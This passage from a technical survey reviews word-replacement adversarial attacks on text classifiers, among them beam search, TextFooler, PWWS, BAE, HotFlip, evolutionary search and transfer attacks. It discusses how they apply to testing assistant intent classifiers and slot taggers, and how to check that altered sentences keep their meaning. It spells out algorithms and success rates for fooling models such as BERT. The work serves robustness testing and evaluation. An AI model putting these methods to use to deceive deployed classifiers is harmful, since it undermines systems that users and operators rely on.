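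Tan and Joty's attacks can keep several partly altered sentences in play at once. This is beam search, and the beam width is the largest number of sentences the search keeps. PolyGloss, the word-level attack, and Bumblebee, the phrase-level attack, follow almost the same steps:

1. Translate the original sentence into the embedded languages, compute its loss, and put it in the beam.
2. Take a sentence from the beam and generate candidates for its next position. PolyGloss takes them from its filtered dictionary entries, and Bumblebee from the phrases it has matched in the translations.
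3. Compute the loss of each new sentence, move on one position, and keep the sentences with the highest losses, up to the beam width.
4. When no positions remain, return the sentence with the highest loss.

Both attacks go through the sentence in order rather than at random. They record the altered sentences that fooled the model and return the two with the highest and lowest loss. The highest-loss sentence is the stronger attack, but the lowest-loss one often has fewer changes, which partly makes up for the attacks not stopping at the first error.

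Bumblebee adds a grammar rule that rejects a replacement if it comes from the same language as the previous word and would disrupt the syntax of the current phrase. The options at each position therefore depend on earlier choices. On the thirteen-language test, the large XLM-RoBERTa model's accuracy fell to 11.3% with this rule and 5.2% without it. The search method was the same, so the extra damage came from allowing more replacements.

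With a width of two, beam search can find the pair of prepositions that the greedy search missed. The printed algorithms don't specify whether the unchanged sentence competes with the altered ones at each step, but assume here that it does:

| After trying | Width 1 keeps | Width 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| from → de | from … to (0.20) | from … to (0.20), de … to (0.18) |
| to → para | from … to (0.20) | de … para (1.10), from … to (0.20) |

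The wider beam keeps "de" even though it lowers the loss slightly, so "de" is still available when the search reaches "to". This works only if a useful first replacement ranks high enough to stay in the beam. In a longer request, several other replacements might push "de" out before the search reaches the second preposition.

### What a wider beam buys

Tan and Joty gained little from widening the beam. They first measured Bumblebee's success rate with a beam width of one and Swahili as the only embedded language, then with either a wider beam or more languages.

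| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success by beam width, with one language | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.7% |
| Success by number of languages, with width 1 | 48.5% | 69.1% | 75.7% |

They estimate that the number of queries grows in proportion to both the beam width and the number of languages. Tripling the width added about one percentage point, while including French and Spanish added 27. As with PolyGloss, extra languages help by supplying more candidates, but they don't suit a tester who wants to imitate bilingual speakers.

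Tan and Joty's main results use a beam width of one, which makes the search greedy. In practice, then, their search differs from Birshert and Artemova's mainly in the number of languages and the order in which it visits the words.

Yoo and colleagues found a somewhat larger benefit in English. They changed only the search method, keeping the candidate replacements and the rules for acceptable sentences the same. Their attacks on BERT substituted WordNet synonyms in short movie reviews and in sentence pairs where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. The percentages of words changed come from texts on which every search method succeeded.

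| Search | Reviews: success | Queries | Words changed | Pairs: success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass in random order | 53.4% | 24 | 17.28% | 46.2% | 11 | 8.65% |
| Greedy over all positions | 59.4% | 69 | 10.26% | 49.6% | 19 | 6.53% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 65.8% | 303 | 10.05% | 52.6% | 49 | 6.50% |

The search in the first row is the closest to Birshert and Artemova's, but it stops at the model's first error and makes the best replacement at each position even if that lowers the loss. The greedy search in the second row compares replacements at every position before making each change, and beam search does the same for each sentence it keeps. The number of queries therefore grows with the square of the text's length for both of these searches, but only linearly for a single pass.

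On the reviews, comparing all positions raised the success rate by 6 points and cut the share of words changed by two fifths. Beam search added another 6.4 points but changed almost as many words as the greedy search and took more than four times as many queries. When the candidates came from counter-fitted word vectors, the success rate was only about 20%, and beam search added 1.2 points on the reviews and 0.3 on the sentence pairs. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, which would include most requests to an assistant. For longer texts, they prefer a single pass that starts with the words that most affect the model's output.

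Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, used much wider beams. Their attack finds several successful alterations and returns the one most similar to the original text, according to an automatic measure. At each step it can also leave a word unchanged, which avoids replacements that do nothing. Their overall score combines success with similarity to the original. They widened the beam until this score rose by less than one point, which gave widths between 10 and 60, depending on dataset and model. The attack fooled nearly every model on nearly every text, but in some settings it took more than a minute per text.

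The altered texts were often poor. In one case, the attack changed "stopped being together", in a sentence about a band, to "stopped being pants". Human judges found that only 7% of a sample of the altered texts kept the original meaning, though almost all of that sample came from attacks on a model trained to resist such changes. Fazla and colleagues partly blame the wide beam. However, they also allowed more candidates per word when they widened it, and the candidates came from a masked language model that isn't designed to preserve meaning, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Still, any search for the highest loss tends to pick bad candidates, and a more thorough search will find more of them, because a wrong word or a wrong label is an easy way to raise the loss.

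For short requests with one candidate per word, a tester may not need a beam. Trying every combination of replacements in a ten-word request takes 1,024 queries, including one for the original, compared with 64 for a beam of width eight and 11 for Birshert and Artemova's single pass. If all 893 requests in the ATIS test set had ten words, the exhaustive search would need about 914,000 queries and the single pass about 9,800. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* uses exhaustive search for small cases and beam search for larger ones, and treats a failed greedy attack as weak evidence that a system is robust. A tester could run the exhaustive search on a sample of short requests to measure how much damage the single pass misses.

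## How other text attacks work and what they reach

Unlike Birshert and Artemova's search, most word-replacement attacks are designed to cause an error with as few changes as possible. They differ mainly in how they choose which words to change, where the new words come from and how much access to the model they need.

### TextFooler

TextFooler, the English synonym attack that Jin and colleagues published in 2019, begins by deleting each word in turn and querying the model on what is left. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the score that the model gives the correct label $Y$ of a text $X$, and let $X_{\setminus w}$ be the text without the word $w$. If the model still predicts $Y$ after the deletion, the importance of the word is the fall in that score:

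$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}).$$

If the deletion makes the model predict another label $\bar{Y}$, the rise in that label's score counts too:

$$I_w = \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})\big) + \big(F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\big).$$

Take the request "list fares to boston", whose correct intent is "airfare", with invented probabilities:

| Word deleted | airfare | flight | Importance |
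|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.15 | |
| list | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| fares | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| to | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| boston | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Without "fares", the model predicts "flight", so the score for "fares" is 0.50 plus 0.45. TextFooler drops stop words (very common words such as "the" and "when") from the ranking and then takes the remaining words in order of importance. For each word, it does the following:

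1. Collect up to 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted word vectors, with a similarity of at least 0.7.
2. Discard those with a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and discard it if an automatic measure finds the new sentence too different in meaning.
4. Query the model on the sentences that are left. If any of them causes an error, return the one most similar to the original and stop.
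5. Otherwise keep the candidate that most lowers the score of the correct label, if any does, and go on to the next word.

The attack fails if it runs out of words. In step 3, the printed algorithm compares the new sentence with the current version, so small shifts in meaning can add up over several replacements. The paper's prose instead describes a comparison with the original.

These are the results for BERT:

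| Texts (average length) | Accuracy before | After | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, MR (20 words) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News, AG (43 words) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews (152 words) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Movie reviews, IMDB (215 words) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI (8 words) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

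The sentence pairs are closest in length to requests made to an assistant. There, changing about one and a half words was usually enough.

A tester has to adapt TextFooler before using it on a joint model. Deleting "boston" to score its importance also deletes a slot value, and a good tagger should then stop predicting a destination. The importance score should therefore cover only the intent and the labels of the remaining words. To test how much the tagger depends on "from" and "to", the tester also has to remove those words from the stop-word list.

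Whether a replacement preserves the correct label also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues point out that changing "kid" to "girl" usually doesn't affect the label of a film review. When the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the same change can mean that the second sentence no longer follows from the first.

### PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), also from 2019, takes its synonyms from WordNet. As Yoo and colleagues describe it, PWWS ranks words by replacing each one with an unknown-word marker, instead of deleting it, and multiplying the resulting change in score by the largest change that any of the word's synonyms can cause. A word therefore ranks high only if the model relies on it and it has a damaging synonym, whereas TextFooler can rank a word first even if it has none.

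PWWS has to try every synonym of every word before it makes its first change. Yoo and colleagues tested the ranking methods on BERT with the same candidate substitutes, taken from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks meanings down into smaller units. On the short movie reviews, the PWWS ranking succeeded on 73.6% of texts with an average of 205 queries, and TextFooler's deletion ranking succeeded on 53.6% with 59. The greedy search over all positions used only slightly more queries than PWWS, 214, and succeeded on 78.6% of texts.

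BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, use BERT to generate candidate words. BERT-Attack masks each word to measure its importance but leaves the original word visible when generating replacements, which pulls them towards the original meaning. BAE masks the word, so BERT predicts replacements from the context alone. BAE can also insert a new word next to an existing one. Le, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Adversarial Text Generation based on Seq2Seq models*, tested BAE on requests to an assistant, where it turned "i rate secret water as a 4" into "i use tap music as a 4". The user is no longer rating a book, so a classifier that changes its prediction is probably correct.

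### How much ranking the words helps

Jin and colleagues thought the ranking was crucial. When they replaced words in random order, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% on the movie reviews, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. On the sentence pairs, it was 59.2%, compared with 4.0%.

Yoo and colleagues found a much smaller effect. On the same kind of movie reviews, ranking by deletion raised the success rate by at most 5 percentage points over a random order, and slightly lowered it with one of the three sets of candidates. The results probably differ because Jin and colleagues let the random attack change only as many words as the ranked one, while Yoo and colleagues let it continue until it had tried every word. A random order wastes changes on unimportant words, which matters much more when changes are limited. Ranking helped more on some long texts. On Yelp reviews with HowNet candidates,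 it raised the success rate from 72.3% to 91.9%.

Ranking words also uses queries. Yoo and colleagues compared the searches' success rates under equal query limits, from zero to 20,000 per Yelp review and from zero to 3,000 per movie review or sentence pair. On both kinds of review, the attacks that rank words first did well within a few queries, but the greedy and beam searches overtook them at higher limits. On the sentence pairs, ranking didn't help enough to justify the queries it used, and other searches succeeded more often under the same limit.

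Requests to an assistant are about as short as those sentence pairs. With one translation per word, ranking the words in a ten-word request takes ten queries, while Birshert and Artemova's search takes eleven for the entire attack. A tester in their position gains little from ranking unless the aim is to find the fewest words that cause an error.

Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, rank words with LIME, a method for explaining a model's predictions. LIME makes many altered copies of a text, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The simple model estimates how much each word contributes to the prediction. The attack replaces the words that contribute most with WordNet synonyms and keeps the altered sentences that fool at least half of a set of substitute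 models. PWWS needs only output scores, but Chiramal and Soh say it requires gradients and present LIME as a way to avoid them.

The evidence is thin. The main test used twelve variants of a single text, "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability." Eleven fooled BERT, one fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. One of the twelve differs from the original only in the capitalization of "Poor". Another example changes a "poor" credit history to a "short" one, which changes the meaning. LIME also needs many queries to explain one prediction, more than it takes to delete each word of a short request once.

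### Replacement guided by gradients

An attacker with access to the weights can estimate the effect of a replacement without trying it. HotFlip, a 2017 attack that mostly changed single characters, works this way, and its estimate applies equally to whole words. Let $\mathbf{e}_w$ be the input vector of the current word, $\mathbf{e}_v$ the vector of a possible replacement, and $\mathbf{g}$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the input vector at that position. To first order,

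$$\mathcal{L}(\text{with } v) - \mathcal{L}(\text{with } w) \approx (\mathbf{e}_v - \mathbf{e}_w) \cdot \mathbf{g}.$$

Suppose the vectors have only two dimensions, "cheap" is (0.2, 0.5) and the gradient is (1.0, −0.4). The numbers are invented.

| Replacement | Vector | Difference from "cheap" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| affordable | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34 |
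| budget | (0.1, 0.2) | (−0.1, −0.3) | −0.10 + 0.12 = 0.02 |

The attacker would try "affordable" first. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient at every position, so the attacker can score every word in the vocabulary at each position using only subtraction and multiplication. A joint model's loss already contains the intent and slot terms, so the same calculation covers both.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is reasonable for a tiny change to a vector. But replacing a word is a large change, so the true effect on the loss can be much smaller than estimated or have the opposite sign. An attacker should therefore check the best few candidates by running the model. When Le and colleagues used gradient-based word scores to steer a text generator, the share of attempts on German requests that fooled the classifier fell from 61.9% to 51.1%. They suggest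 that local gradients in word-vector space can't account for replacing a whole word.

A high gradient estimate does not show that a replacement word preserves the meaning. Xu and colleagues tuned several attacks until each left a sentiment classifier with roughly 75% accuracy, then compared the altered reviews. HotFlip was faster than TextFooler, taking 0.3 seconds per review instead of one second, but its automatic similarity score was 38.1, compared with 84.1 for TextFooler. In one review, HotFlip changed "hard to deal with" to "ginko to deal with". Restricting the candidates to synonyms or translations would help preserve meaning. However, if each word has only one translation, trying them all takes so few queries that using the gradient saves almost none.

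### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary attack keeps a population of altered texts. In each generation, it favours the texts that bring the model closest to an error, combines pairs of them and makes further random changes. Because each text can contain several changes, the attack can find pairs like the two Portuguese prepositions that the greedy search missed.

The drawback of evolutionary search is the number of queries it needs. On short movie reviews with WordNet synonyms, Yoo and colleagues' genetic algorithm fooled BERT on 65.6% of texts, using 1,063 queries on average. Particle swarm optimisation, which also combines each text with the best ones found so far, reached 65.4% with 2,078 queries. Beam search with a width of eight did about as well with fewer than a third of the genetic algorithm's queries. When all methods had the same query limit, both evolutionary methods fell behind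 beam search.

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, tried to make the changes less random. Their attack, GAversary, stores each altered text as a list of positions and replacement words, starting with up to five changes in each. To make a new change, it picks a word, looks at up to four words on either side, and collects words whose vectors fit that context. It then chooses the one that moves the model furthest towards an error.

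| BERT on short movie reviews | Accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.2% | | |
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |

A2T is a 2021 attack that uses gradients to choose which words to change. GAversary did the most damage, but it was also the least constrained, with no limits on part of speech or similarity in meaning. The experiment therefore can't show that evolutionary search beats the search methods in BAE and A2T. Some of GAversary's changes are plain mistakes, such as replacing "the screen" with "per screen".

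Singh and colleagues also noticed that all three attacks replaced proper nouns, for example swapping Melbourne for other Australian cities. Such a swap would keep the slot label correct but change the meaning of the user's request.

### Attacks that see only labels, or nothing

*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) uses shorter pieces of the text to measure progress when the model returns only its predicted label. It gets the model's label for each sentence separately, then finds groups of sentences that still get the original label. A synonym that changes the label of one sentence or group counts as progress, even if the label of the whole text stays the same. The attack uses parts of speech to decide which words to replace first, and tries adjectives early because they often carry sentiment. Once it has caused an error, it undoes every replacement it didn't need.

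On the short movie reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 42.3% after an average of 190 queries. Without the groups of sentences, it fell only to 75%. The groups help little against an assistant, because most requests are a single sentence. But a tagger's output is more informative than one label for a whole review. Even without probabilities, an attacker who knows the correct labels can count the model's errors after each replacement, though the count gives no guidance until the first error.

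Transfer attacks search on a substitute model and send only the finished text to the target. Jin and colleagues had limited success with this. Two older kinds of network still correctly labelled 84% to 85% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT. On the sentence pairs, their accuracy was 58% and 55%.

*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does much better by using four substitute models and ten attempts per text. It combines the substitutes' predictions using several sets of weights, so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one model. For each set, it replaces important words until it exceeds the permitted amount of change, then restores the original words that matter least. It ranks the resulting texts by how well they still fool the substitutes after a few more synonym changes, since a text that works only in one exact wording is unlikely to transfer. It then tries the ten highest-ranked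 texts on the target.

| Success against BERT | Queries allowed | MR | AG | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (sees scores) | 100 | 47.1% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 7.1% |
| HQA-Attack (sees labels) | 100 | 61.4% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| SEP-Attack (sees neither while searching) | 10 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 93.0% | 99.1% |

The limit of 100 queries explains much of TextFooler's poor results. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so TextFooler would run out of queries before it had ranked them all. The fairest comparison is on the short reviews, where the gap is smallest. Liu and colleagues' own tests also suggest the more elaborate parts of SEP-Attack contribute little. On the AG news texts, choosing the weights at random gave 57.3%, and skipping the final ranking gave 58.4%.

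An outsider would need substitute models trained on the same intents and slots to use a transfer attack against an assistant. A developer, who already has the real model, doesn't need them. Transfer can still save a developer work if altered requests made for one version of a model also expose weaknesses in the next.

### Generators that rewrite the text

With a trained generator, most of the computation happens before the attack. Xu and colleagues trained a generator to reproduce its input while fooling a sentiment classifier. Its training loss is the sum of three terms, which penalize failing to reproduce the words, drifting from the original's average word vector, and leaving the classifier confident of the correct label. Gradients can't flow through the discrete choice of words, so during training the generator passes the classifier a probability distribution over the vocabulary, with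 nearly all the probability on one word, instead of a single word. The trained generator alters a review in 0.03 seconds, a tenth of the time HotFlip takes.

The basic generator learned to attack almost only negative reviews, reducing accuracy on them to 28.4% while accuracy on positive reviews stayed at 99.8%. Forcing a balance between the two classes fixed this, but two human readers then agreed that only 12% of a sample had kept the original sentiment. Xu and colleagues raised this to 68% by aiming for less confident errors, using counter-fitted vectors, and copying every word of the original except the few that matter most to a classifier. A generator that targets intent classifiers could fail in the same way, by writing a request that really does have a different intent.

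Le and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, built a generator for exactly this task. It learns from requests that users have already made:

1. Let the target classifier label a large collection of unlabelled requests.
2. Find pairs of requests that are close in meaning, according to their sentence vectors, but received different intents.
3. Keep the pairs that a separate model, the paraphrase detector, accepts as equivalent.
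4. Train T5, a text-to-text language model, to turn one request of each pair into the other.
5. For a new request, generate several rewrites. From those that change the predicted intent and pass the detector, return the closest to the original.

They compared it with other attacks on two public collections of requests to assistants, SNIPS and MASSIVE, and on German and French requests from a commercial assistant. In each cell below, the first number is the share of attempts that fooled the classifier, and the second is the share that fooled it and passed the detector.

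| Attack | SNIPS | MASSIVE | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 73.9 / 65.7% | 18.1 / 18.0% | 43.4 / 9.9% | 70.5 / 25.2% |
| BAE | 51.1 / 46.9% | 67.3 / 66.8% | 66.9 / 14.6% | 78.4 / 28.2% |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 58.0 / 49.1% | 70.1 / 69.5% | 92.4 / 27.6% | 94.2 / 30.5% |
| Amazon's generator | 90.4 / 12.0% | 84.7 / 84.1% | 61.9 / 46.7% | 86.4 / 45.1% |

Le and colleagues write that their method beats the others once the detector has filtered the alterations. That holds for three of the four collections, but on SNIPS only 12% of the generator's attempts passed, far fewer than for the three other attacks shown. The detector's reliability is also doubtful, since on MASSIVE it accepted more than 99% of the successful alterations from every attack. The test also favours the generator on the commercial data, because the generator was trained on pairs that the detector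 had approved.

The generator's rewrites sound much more like real requests than "i use tap music as a 4", but they don't always preserve the details. It changed "rate this textbook a zero" to "give this textbook a three", which keeps the intent but changes the rating. This is a fair test for an intent classifier, but a tester who reused the old slot values would mark a correct prediction of "three" as an error.

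*PromptAttack* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2023) avoids that problem by leaving the slot values unchanged. It attacks dialogue state trackers, which record what a user has asked for over a whole conversation. The attack masks some of the other words, adds a misleading prefix, such as a statement that the price range is "expensive" when the user wants something cheap, and uses a language model to fill the gaps. The prefix makes the model more likely to choose words that might push the tracker towards the wrong value. The attack removes the prefix after the gaps are filled.

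In a second version, Dong and colleagues replaced the written prefix with a series of vectors. They tuned these on one tracker, TripPy, and then used them on the others. TripPy originally got every slot right in 61.3% of turns. The written prefix lowered this to 53.6%, and the most effective tuned prefix lowered it to 52.0%. On another tracker, SimpleTOD, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 25.0%.

### The attacks side by side

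The query counts below are averages for BERT on short movie reviews unless otherwise marked in the table. They come from experiments with different candidate substitutions and different limits on how much the meaning could change, so they are only a rough guide to how many queries each attack needs.

| Attack | Access needed | What it changes | Queries | Do slot labels carry over? | Variation it reaches |
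|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birshert and Artemova | Loss | Words, or words aligned with them in a translation | 11 for a ten-word request | Yes, with a rule for longer replacements | Code-switching between two languages |
| Tan and Joty | Loss | Words or phrases | Grows with beam width and number of languages | Yes for words; phrases need care at slot boundaries | Mixing of many languages |
| TextFooler | Scores | Words | 166 | Yes, if the word keeps its role | Synonyms |
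| PWWS | Scores | Words | 71 | Yes, if the word keeps its role | Synonyms |
| BERT-Attack | Scores | Words | One per word to rank, then one per candidate | Only if the meaning survives | Words that fit the context |
| BAE | Scores | Words, sometimes inserted | 63 | Insertions need a label of their own | Words that fit the context |
| LIME ranking | Scores | Words | Not reported | Yes, if the word keeps its role | Synonyms |
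| HotFlip | Weights and gradients | Characters or words | One gradient calculation per round, plus checks | Only if the meaning survives | Typos or arbitrary words |
| GAversary | Scores | Words | 133 | Only if the meaning survives | Loosely related words |
| TextDecepter | Labels | Words | 190 | Yes, if the word keeps its role | Synonyms |
| SEP-Attack | None during the search | Words | 10 | Yes, if the word keeps its role | Synonyms |
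| Xu and colleagues' generator | Gradients, in training only | A few words | None after training | Mostly, by position | Near-copies of the original |
| Amazon's generator | Labels | The whole request | One per rewrite | No, the request needs new labels | Rewording in the style of real users |
| PromptAttack | Predicted slots; gradients for the tuned version | Words outside slot values | Several per request | Yes, the values stay the same | Changes to the carrier phrase |

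All the attacks that use scores could in principle use a joint model's loss instead, and all could take translations as candidates. The survey by Li and colleagues sorts attacks by access and by the unit they change, which are largely independent choices. Birshert and Artemova mainly added a source of candidates and a way to carry over the slot labels. A tester could, for example, use these translations in TextFooler's search to find how few foreign words it takes to break a parse.

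### What word replacement cannot reach

People rephrase requests in many ways that don't match the original word for word. For example, "show flights from boston to denver" can become "to denver from boston, what flights are there". Replacing words with synonyms or translations can't produce that order, although the slot labels would be easy to keep because each could move with its word.

Speakers also leave words out. Someone might say "boston denver tomorrow", and most people would read the first city as the departure. An attack could allow an empty replacement for words in the carrier phrase, but deleting "from" and "to" removes the evidence for the original labels, and deleting a slot value changes the correct answer.

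Misspellings are easier to add because the search can use candidates from any source. A tester can list "bostn" as a candidate for "boston" and keep the label. DeepWordBug, a 2018 attack, makes this kind of edit to important words, and it fooled the German and French classifiers more often than any other method in Le and colleagues' comparison. A model that handles every synonym correctly may still fail on a typo, so a word-replacement score doesn't measure how well it handles hurried typing.

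Spoken requests contain hesitations, repetitions and corrections. Dong and colleagues simulated these as a baseline by adding "um", repeating words and inserting a wrong value followed by "sorry, I mean" and the right one. This needed no search, yet it lowered the accuracy of one tracker, TRADE, from 49.4% to 31.7%, a larger drop than the best version of PromptAttack achieved (to 35.7%). Random synonym replacements, insertions, swaps and deletions lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

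Corrections also create a labelling problem that replacement does not. In "flights to boston, sorry, i mean denver", the user wants to go to Denver. BIO labels have no tag for a value the speaker has withdrawn, so the tester has to decide whether to label "boston" as a destination or as part of the carrier phrase, and the model's score depends on that choice.

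## Checking that the altered sentence keeps its meaning and sounds natural

When a replacement changes the model's prediction, either the model has made a mistake or the correct answer has changed. A tester who scores the prediction against the old labels can't tell which. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler turned a film reviewer's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction went from positive to negative, which counts as a successful attack, although many people would also judge the new wording to be negative.

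An altered request is a valid adversarial example only if it fools the model and people would still give it the labels in the answer key. Suppose the model gets a share $a$ of the altered requests right. People then find that the key still holds for a share $v_r$ of those requests and a share $v_w$ of the ones the model got wrong. Its accuracy on the requests with correct keys is

$$\frac{a\,v_r}{a\,v_r + (1-a)\,v_w}.$$

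In an invented case, the model scores 20% under attack and $v_r$ is 95%. Its accuracy on valid requests is 28% if the key holds for 60% of the apparent errors, and 70% if it holds for only 10%.

A search that rewards classifier errors tends to find substitutions that make the original label wrong. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, compared the words that four attacks removed from news articles with the words they inserted. Of the words PWWS removed, 60% were relatively most common in articles on the correct topic, compared with only 16% of the words it inserted. With four topics, the figure for random words would be about 25%, so some of the replacements are real evidence for another topic.

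### Automatic checks and what gets past them

Most attacks try to preserve meaning by requiring a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of the old and new words. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested how well this separates good replacements from bad ones. For words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles, they looked up synonyms in the right sense and several kinds of unsuitable word. They then scored how reliably the synonyms had the higher similarity, on a scale where a perfect check scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

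| Unsuitable replacement | Score against right-sense synonyms |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

A similarity threshold removes opposites and unrelated words but lets through many synonyms that match a different sense of the original word. Raising the threshold favours other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", which keep the meaning but usually break the grammar.

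Checks on whole sentences work in the same way, with an encoder that turns each text into one vector. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news articles and found that antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or more, and many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The usual encoders are trained to distinguish sentences about different things, and they see few pairs that share nearly all their words. A tester can expect them to rate "flights from boston" and "flights to boston" as very similar, even though the meanings differ.

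TextFooler compares each new version with the previous one rather than with the original, which makes the check much weaker. When Hauser and colleagues compared each version with the original at the same thresholds, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news articles and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. With no sentence check, the success rates were 88.8% and 91.4%, so TextFooler's check had blocked almost no attacks.

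Part-of-speech rules catch a different kind of mistake, but TextFooler's rule lets nouns and verbs replace each other. In one of Morris and colleagues' samples, "forces us to confront" became "vigour we to confronted", presumably because "force" as a noun can mean vigour. A stricter rule would prevent swaps between nouns and verbs, but it would still let "to" replace "from", since both are prepositions.

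Some testers also check grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. It works especially poorly on lower-case text that has already been split into words, as Morris and colleagues noticed with film reviews. ATIS requests have much the same format. An English grammar checker is also of little use on requests that deliberately mix English and German.

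Automatic scores can be high even when the altered texts are poor. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), a competition entry that combined several attacks, scored much higher for keeping meaning on automatic measures than in a manual check, which found that only 11% of the adversarial examples kept their meaning.

### What happens when the thresholds are tightened

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set the thresholds. They showed crowd workers each original text beside its altered version, with the differences highlighted, and asked how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and those of an older genetic attack 2.70, both below the standard of 4 ("agree") that the team used.

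They then looked for thresholds that would meet this standard. Based on ratings of word pairs, they raised the minimum word similarity from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. With that fixed, they ran the attack at sentence similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, had workers rate 100 examples at each, and chose 0.98. They also rejected any replacement that introduced an error LanguageTool could detect, but they did not change the search.

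| BERT on | Meaning rating before | After | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Removing only that threshold let the attack succeed on 53% to 87% of texts. Removing only the sentence threshold let it succeed on 23% to 45%, and removing only the grammar check raised the success rate by less than two percentage points.

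These results show that TextFooler's reported success depended heavily on loose limits, but not that BERT can cope with nearly every valid synonym. Hauser and colleagues point out that such high thresholds also discard many replacements that people accept. With a word threshold of 0.7 and a sentence threshold of 0.85, they measured success rates of 22.5% on news and 42.6% on Yelp. Raising the thresholds to 0.8 and 0.9 lowered the rates to 7.5% and 11.1%.

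Chiang and Lee also found that the tightened attack mostly changes the form of a word, such as the tense of a verb, and that LanguageTool misses many of the resulting errors. One of Morris and colleagues' examples fools BERT by changing "film" to "films". The tightened attack therefore partly tests how a model handles bad grammar. Its thresholds also don't transfer easily between encoders. Morris and colleagues used a version of BERT trained to measure sentence similarity, and a threshold of 0.98 may be much stricter or looser with another encoder.

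### Estimating how many whole attacks are valid

For each of four attacks on BERT, Hauser and colleagues showed five crowd workers 100 word replacements, each in an 11-word excerpt, and asked them to rate their agreement that the replacement preserved the meaning on a seven-point scale. They counted a replacement as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). The share of valid replacements was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

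An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every replacement is. If a share $p(i)$ of successful attacks replace $i$ words, and each replacement is valid with probability $q$, then the share of valid attacks is approximately

$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^{\,i}.$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, and the chance that all the replacements are valid shrinks quickly:

| Words replaced | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
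|---|---|---|---|---|
| All valid | 24% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

Nearly all valid attacks thus changed only one or two words, and such attacks are uncommon. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on news articles from the training set, only 11% of its successful attacks changed so few words. Even if each of these had changed one word and all the others exactly three, the formula would put the valid share at only 3.9%. Hauser and colleagues estimated this share at about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. They therefore claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

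Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the replacements in a text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is false. They argue that the true figures are probably even lower, partly because three of the attacks choose the final replacement for its similarity, so it tends to be milder than the earlier ones. For example, if two replacements have a 14% and a 34% chance of being valid, both are valid 4.8% of the time, compared with 5.8% if each had the average chance of 24%. They also expect readers to judge a sentence with several changes more harshly than each change alone.

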